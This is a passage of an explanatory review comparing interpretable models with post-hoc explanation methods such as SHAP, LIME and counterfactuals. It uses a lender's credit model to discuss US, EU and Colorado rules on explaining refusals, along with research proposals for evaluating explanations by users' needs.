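The commentary describes two acceptable ways to select reasons from a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. It then reports the factors on which the applicant did worst by comparison. In the lender's additive model, where more points mean more risk, these are the factors on which the applicant's points are furthest above the chosen average.

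| | High debt | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant's points | +12.5 | +17.5 |
| Average for all applicants | 0 | 0 |
| Approved applicants closest to the limit | −12.5 | +17.5 |
| Gap from all applicants | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| Gap from applicants who only just passed | 25 | 0 |

The first comparison ranks the missed payment above the debt. The second leaves only the debt, because the people who barely passed had also missed a payment. The two methods produce different notices even though both are lawful and the model is completely transparent. Listing both factors is safest, since removing either one would have reversed the decision.

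Post-hoc methods sometimes give the same result as the official ones. In an additive model, Shapley values measured against all applicants equal the gaps in the fourth row, so SHAP would select the same reasons. The neural network is more difficult because 30 points of the refused applicant's risk belong to neither factor alone. The commentary also allows any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of the two it describes, but those two assume that each factor has its own score. A lender using a neural network must therefore choose how to divide the 30 points and be able to defend that choice.

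A lender that used LIME without fixing the random seed might give different reasons to two identical applicants. This does not make a black box unlawful, but the lender needs evidence that its explanations are faithful, which it would not need for a model it can read.

The CFPB issued more specific guidance in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which said that using a complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from giving accurate reasons for a refusal. The agency withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with a 2023 circular on the sample forms and dozens of other documents (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). This removed an official interpretation but left the regulation in place. The agency then changed other parts of Regulation B from July 2026, mainly by removing liability for practices that have unequal effects on different groups. None of the three principal changes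 listed in Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) concerns the reasons for a refusal.

A refused applicant may also want to know whether the lender's records are right. If the missed payment was an error, the applicant needs to find out where the error came from. When an outside company's report contributed to the refusal, the lender must identify that company, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

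Colorado goes further from 1 January 2027. According to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026), banks there will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data that the AI used to refuse a loan and give them a way to correct mistakes. The rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). However, a list of data does not explain a refusal, because an applicant could check every entry in a list of two thousand features and still not know which one mattered.

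### What an EU lender must explain

In the European Union, the main duty to explain automated decisions comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer makes a significant decision about them without human involvement. The duty can still apply when a person makes the final decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

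In February 2025, the Court explained what "meaningful" requires in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form the person can understand. Handing over a complicated formula is not enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their data had been different.

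That is close to a counterfactual explanation, which the lender can provide for either kind of model. The lender could tell the refused applicant that the predicted risk was 70%, that it would have been 30% without the debt, and that anyone at 50% or below is approved. The lender can check these figures by running the network again, so this kind of post-hoc explanation is both faithful and easy to understand. It also contains more than a US notice has to. But the applicant might still want to know about the missed payment, and the ruling does not settle how many such alternatives the lender has to list.

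The lender's four-row table would probably also meet the standard, because an applicant can understand all of it. An additive model with 4,456 terms would not if the lender simply handed it over, even though researchers class it as interpretable. Neither EU nor US law requires lenders to use interpretable models. The laws concern what the applicant receives, so the choice of model mainly affects how much work the lender must do to produce an accurate explanation.

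The AI Act also grants a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk AI systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. This right applies only where other EU law does not already grant one, so it may add little for borrowers. The EU has moved the main deadline for these systems to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*), so an applicant refused credit in late 2026 could not rely on this right.

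Under a revised Consumer Credit Directive, due to apply from 20 November 2026, an applicant whose creditworthiness is assessed automatically can ask for a member of staff to explain the assessment clearly, listen to the applicant's view and review the decision. The employee then has to understand the explanation well enough to answer questions about it. A short rule list would make that easier. An employee who works from SHAP scores would need training, since few of the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' survey could accurately describe what such scores mean.

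## Proposals for joining the two around users' needs

A notice can satisfy the law without helping a refused applicant decide what to do next, and it does not help a developer find a fault in the model. Several groups of researchers have therefore proposed choosing and judging methods by what a particular person needs to find out, whichever field the method comes from.

### Three standards for every method

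Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning: definitions, methods, and applications*, use "interpretable machine learning" for both fields and apply three standards to both. Predictive accuracy is how well the model fits the facts. Descriptive accuracy is how well an interpretation captures what the model has learned, which is close to faithfulness. Relevance is whether an interpretation gives a particular audience insight into the problem they care about.

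The lender's additive model shows how the first two standards are related. It is the same formula as the equal-weight surrogate for the network, and it is off by 7.5 percentage points for every kind of applicant. If the lender predicts with the formula, the description is perfect but the predictions are wrong by that amount. If the lender instead predicts with the network and uses the formula to explain it, the predictions are right and the explanation is off by 7.5 points. The same applicants are refused either way, but if the lender sets interest rates by predicted risk, borrowers would pay the wrong rate with the formula, while with the network they would pay the right rate but get a wrong explanation of it.

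Under this proposal, a paper on explaining black boxes would also have to report how accurate the black box is, because readers can learn little about lending from a faithful account of a bad model. Murdoch and colleagues also advise against interpreting any part of a model that changes when the data change slightly. But their definition of relevance doesn't include a way to measure insight. Measuring it is the hardest part, and most later proposals try to do so.

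In 2024, Pinto and Paquette described a study, then still under way, using a shared test on a neural network designed to be interpretable. The network detects students who exploit a tutoring program instead of learning from it. Participants see the network's patterns, predict whether it will flag a series of actions, and pick a change that would reverse its decision. They treat the share of correct answers as a measure of both faithfulness and intelligibility. A high score would be good evidence of both, but a low score wouldn't show which was missing.

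### Knowledge and goals instead of job titles

Researchers often describe an audience as "experts", "end users" or "model consumers". *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) points out that "model consumers" covers both doctors and patients, who need different explanations. It instead describes people by what they know and, separately, by what they want. Their knowledge can be formal (theories), instrumental (how to use tools) or personal (experience and values), and it can concern machine learning, the subject of the data or the wider social setting. For the lender, the categories might look like this:

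| | Formal | Instrumental | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | How training reduces error | How to run SHAP | A feel for which settings work |
| Lending | Credit law | How to read a credit report | Remembering that the bank lost a payment |
| Social setting | The history of redlining | Familiarity with other automated systems | Attitudes to banks in one's community |

(Redlining was the practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods, often because of residents' race.)

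Users' needs have three levels. The top level consists of two long-term goals, understanding and trust. The middle level consists of seven objectives, such as improving a model, complying with rules, acting on an output and contesting a decision. The bottom level consists of tasks, such as judging whether one prediction is reliable. A single task can serve several objectives. For example, a credit officer might check a prediction's reliability to decide whether to follow it, and a refused applicant might check it to contest the refusal.

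Joining the two fields around users' needs would change whom researchers recruit and what they ask participants to do. It would also let refused applicants help find faults, since an applicant who knows nothing about machine learning may be the only person who knows that a record is wrong.

Suresh and colleagues applied their categories to 58 papers. They found users with instrumental knowledge of machine learning in 23 papers, formal knowledge in 15, and personal knowledge in only two. This shows that the categories can describe existing research and reveal gaps in it, but testing whether they lead to more useful explanations would require experiments.

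### Matching methods to diagnostic uses

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning: Moving From Mythos to Diagnostics*, compare explanation methods to medical tests. An X-ray can show a broken bone and a heart monitor can show an irregular rhythm, but neither lets a doctor "understand" a patient's health in general. Chen and colleagues accept Rudin's description of explanations as summary statistics and ask when such summaries are useful. They think an interpretable model should be tested in the same way as a post-hoc method, though it may do better.

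Their procedure has three steps:

1. Researchers and users agree on a narrow problem. "Debug the model" is too broad, but "find out whether the model recognizes tennis rackets by the people holding them" is specific enough.
2. They check whether an ordinary tool, such as the model's confidence, already solves the problem. If it doesn't, they choose methods that seem to answer the question.
3. They test whether each method is faithful for that purpose, and then whether it helps with the problem. They can start with a simulation before recruiting people.

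In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) tried the simulation step. They trained programs to do a user's task with the information the user would see, then compared the programs' accuracy with that of people recruited online, 20 for each kind of help. The two tasks were to say whether raising a feature would raise the model's output, and whether the training data contained the same planted error in people's ages that Kaur and colleagues had used.

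| Help given | Raising a feature: program | Raising a feature: people | Planted error: program | Planted error: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% | 100% | 67.4% |
| Additive model | 63.5% | 45.7% | 100% | 64.4% |
| No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The best method depended on the task, and the additive model, the only interpretable method, did about as well as SHAP on both tasks. This supports matching methods to uses instead of first choosing between the two fields. In the first task, however, participants saw only the additive model's feature scores for a single case. The model's full curve would have shown them whether the output rises as a feature increases, so the comparison left out one of the main advantages of an interpretable model.

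The programs identified the more helpful methods but were much more accurate than people, so their scores can't predict how much a method will help people. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* likewise concludes that simulations can't yet replace tests with people, partly because simulations leave out people's cognitive biases.

Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, applied the simulation to the payments from the study of three fraud analysts. The programs lost between 7.1% and 10.3% of revenue with explanations and 9.7% with the risk score alone, but the differences were not statistically significant. These results agree with the analysts' own, but this is weak evidence for simulations because both studies were small enough to miss a real difference. The programs were also no better than the original fraud model's score at predicting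 which payments an analyst would call fraudulent.

### The value of an explanation

Guo, Ustun and Hullman, in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, measure an explanation by how much it improves decisions. Researchers first specify the available choices, the uncertain fact that matters, and a score for each combination. A credit officer can lend or refuse, and the uncertain fact is whether the applicant will default. A simple score gives one point for lending to someone who repays or refusing someone who would have defaulted. (A real lender would probably give defaults more weight.)

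The researchers then calculate how well an ideal decision-maker could do, one who knows how often each kind of applicant defaults and always makes the best choice. An explanation computed from the application form and the model's prediction can't help this decision-maker, who already uses all the relevant information in the form, so it can help only people who overlook something.

Suppose the credit officers refuse everyone who has missed a payment. On the lender's 400 old loans, the ideal decision-maker would do as follows.

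| What the ideal decision-maker knows | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the applicant | 67.5% |
| Only whether the applicant has high debt | 67.5% |
| Only what the officers decided | 67.5% |
| What the officers decided, and whether the applicant has high debt | 77.5% |
| The whole form | 77.5% |

Guo and colleagues define three values:

- **Theoretical value** is the best score with the form minus the best score without it, here 10 points. If it is close to zero, the task is a poor place to test explanations.
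- **Human-complementary value** is the best score with the form minus the best score from the officers' decisions alone, also 10 points here. It measures what the officers are missing.
- **Behavioural value** is the officers' own score with the explanation minus their score without it. If they went from 67.5% to 72.5%, it would be 5 points, or half of what was available.

An explanation that mentions only the applicant's debt is worth nothing by itself, because an ideal decision-maker who knew only that would still lend to everyone. But it could be worth the full 10 points to these officers, because they ignore debt. An explanation that mentions only the missed payment would be worth nothing to them. The best explanation therefore depends on what its users already do, and researchers can find that out before they show anyone an explanation.

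In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman recommends checking the first two values before running an experiment, then comparing the behavioural value with them. Even then, an improvement can be hard to interpret. In the experiment on deceptive hotel reviews, highlighting words with LIME raised people's accuracy by 10 points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7. The margins of error overlap. Random highlights contain no information about whether a review is honest, so much of the gain may have come from something else, such as closer reading. Hullman's method can measure how much information was available, but it can't show that people improved because they used it.

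Guo and colleagues also tried the method on sparse autoencoders, with a language model in place of human auditors. The task was to decide whether a network had learned from toxic comments. The three most important features contained almost all the useful information, but they raised the simulated auditor's accuracy by only 2 points, and five features raised it by 4. The auditor had trouble using the explanation, so a more informative one would have made little difference.

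A score can also leave out things people care about. One reader of Hullman's article imagined a loan officer who learns that the model rejected an applicant because their work is less secure, and that it is less secure because they are transgender. The officer approves the loan on principle. The explanation would lower the officer's score but arguably lead to a better decision. Hullman agreed that a fuller theory should cover cases where the score is wrong. Refused applicants may also be owed a reason, even if it doesn't change what they do.

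### The 2026 proposal

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that researchers have produced methods faster than they have decided what the methods are for. The group includes Rudin; Himabindu Lakkaraju, who develops post-hoc methods; and Wortman Vaughan, who studies how people use them. They prefer interpretable models where feasible and criticize post-hoc methods that are presented as helping people. Their criticism does not extend to research on the inner workings of networks done purely for scientific understanding.

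They describe four connected challenges:

- **Definitions.** Researchers have no agreed definition of an explanation, or even of a "concept" inside a network. Settings such as the size of LIME's neighbourhood have no stated meaning.
- **Properties.** Faithfulness is usually necessary but seldom enough. A counterfactual that tells an applicant to be younger may be perfectly faithful and completely useless.
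- **Evaluation.** Researchers treat proofs, automatic measures and experiments with people as separate activities, so nobody knows whether a good score on one predicts success on another.
- **Applications.** Authors rarely say who can act on an explanation or what they can change. A developer can retrain the lender's model, but a credit officer may only be able to correct a record.

Their checklist for papers has five items, which would apply to the lender roughly as follows.

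| Item | Would pass | Would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Clear definition | "The smallest change that reverses a refusal" | "The concepts the network understands" |
| Falsifiable claims | "Developers will find more planted faults" | A claim that no experiment could refute |
| Faithfulness | Running the network on the changed application | Showing a convincing picture |
| Application | Notices to refused applicants | "Helps trust" |
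| Evaluation in context | Applicants use the notice to choose what to change | Only scores on artificial data |

Most of the list applies equally to interpretable models. The lender's table would need no faithfulness test, but its designers would still have to say whom it helps and show that it helps them.

Experiments with people are expensive, so Moshkovitz and colleagues propose validating automatic measures for one task at a time. The lender could give its developers several explanation methods and count how many faulty networks they find with each. If developers found more faulty networks using the methods with better masking scores, the lender could use those scores to screen new methods for that task. It would need to test more than a few methods, because two unrelated rankings of three methods agree perfectly one time in six. It would also have to repeat the validation for loan officers,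 since a measure that predicts success at debugging may not predict better lending decisions.

The simulation by Chen, Johnson and colleagues comes close to this idea, but such work is rare. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that only about 4% of the papers they reviewed claimed to simulate a user study.

Moshkovitz and colleagues consider three objections. The first is that the field is too young for foundations, since many current methods are broken and researchers would do better to discard them and try others. They reply that they mean setting goals and tests that future methods would have to meet, not proving theorems about current ones. These goals and tests would also help researchers decide what to discard.

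The second objection is that new methods bring useful results sooner. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept this for the short term but expect foundations to prevent wasted work and bring larger advances later. This is plausible, though they offer little evidence for it, and a developer with a faulty model today can't wait for those advances.

The third objection is that methods often come before theory, as happened in deep learning. They reply that anyone could measure progress in deep learning by checking whether predictions improved, whereas explanation research has no such measure. This is their most convincing reply, and the work on steering language models supports it. Once researchers had a common score in AxBench, they could see that autoencoders did badly and that a later version did much better. But researchers could build AxBench only because there were already methods to compare, so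 some methods have to come before good tests.

It is less clear what the common signal should be. Srinivas, who co-wrote the joint paper, hopes in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* (2026) for an equivalent of ImageNet, the image-recognition contest that became computer vision's shared measure of progress. The joint paper also raises the question of what such a benchmark would be, but it rejects a universal benchmark for tests with people because the tasks in those tests differ. A set of benchmarks, one for each common task, would fit the rest of the proposal better.

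Srinivas admits that the group's own papers don't always satisfy the checklist. Each item has been achieved in some earlier paper, but the checklist is too recent for anyone to know whether it improves research.

### Four audiences for one lender

Some software already offers methods from both fields. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) presents an IBM toolkit with eight methods and a tree of questions for choosing among them. In its lending example, a loan officer sees similar past applicants, a rejected applicant learns which features to change, and a bank executive gets a simple surrogate for the whole model. A later paper on the toolkit, *AI Explainability 360* (2021), adds a data scientist who uses an interpretable rule model. *PiML Toolbox for Interpretable Machine Learning Model Development and Diagnostics* (Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues, 2023)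 presents a toolbox that combines interpretable models, LIME and SHAP with tests for weak spots, robustness and fairness, and includes examples from banking.

These packages make it easier to try both kinds of method, but offering a method to an audience doesn't show that the method helps them. The lender could combine the proposals like this.

| Audience | Question | Suitable method | Test of success |
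|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Has the model learned an error in the data? | An additive model's curves, or SHAP values plotted for many applicants | Planted errors found, and sound models wrongly rejected |
| Loan officer | Should I follow this recommendation? | A short rule list, or similar past applicants and whether they repaid | Correct decisions with and without the explanation, counted separately for right and wrong recommendations |
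| Refused applicant | What would get me approved, and is my record right? | The four-row table, or counterfactuals checked on the network | Applicants approved after making the stated change, and planted record errors noticed |
| Regulator | Does the lender follow the law for every group? | The complete readable model, or tests of the network on altered applications | Planted violations found, and lawful models wrongly condemned |

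The developer's row has the most direct support, since both methods helped people in Chen, Johnson and colleagues' experiment find the planted error. But those participants only had to say whether a particular kind of error was present. The data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study had to notice errors without knowing what to look for, and they missed most of them.

For an approved applicant, Arya and colleagues suggest showing the loan officer similar people whom the bank approved in the past. This shows that the recommendation is consistent with past practice, but those approvals may have been mistakes, so the officer also needs to know whether those people repaid their loans. The toolkit's later demonstration includes that information.

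The test for refused applicants has to continue after they receive the notice. If the lender retrains its model while an applicant is paying off the debt, a counterfactual that was correct in January may be wrong by June. Retraining an interpretable model causes the same problem. The lender could avoid it by promising to approve applicants who make the stated change within a fixed period.

A regulator would need to measure a surrogate's agreement with the network within each group, or test the network directly, because average agreement can be high even when the surrogate fails on a small group. If a protected group makes up 2% of applicants, the surrogate could disagree with the network on every one of them and still agree with it on 98% of all applicants.
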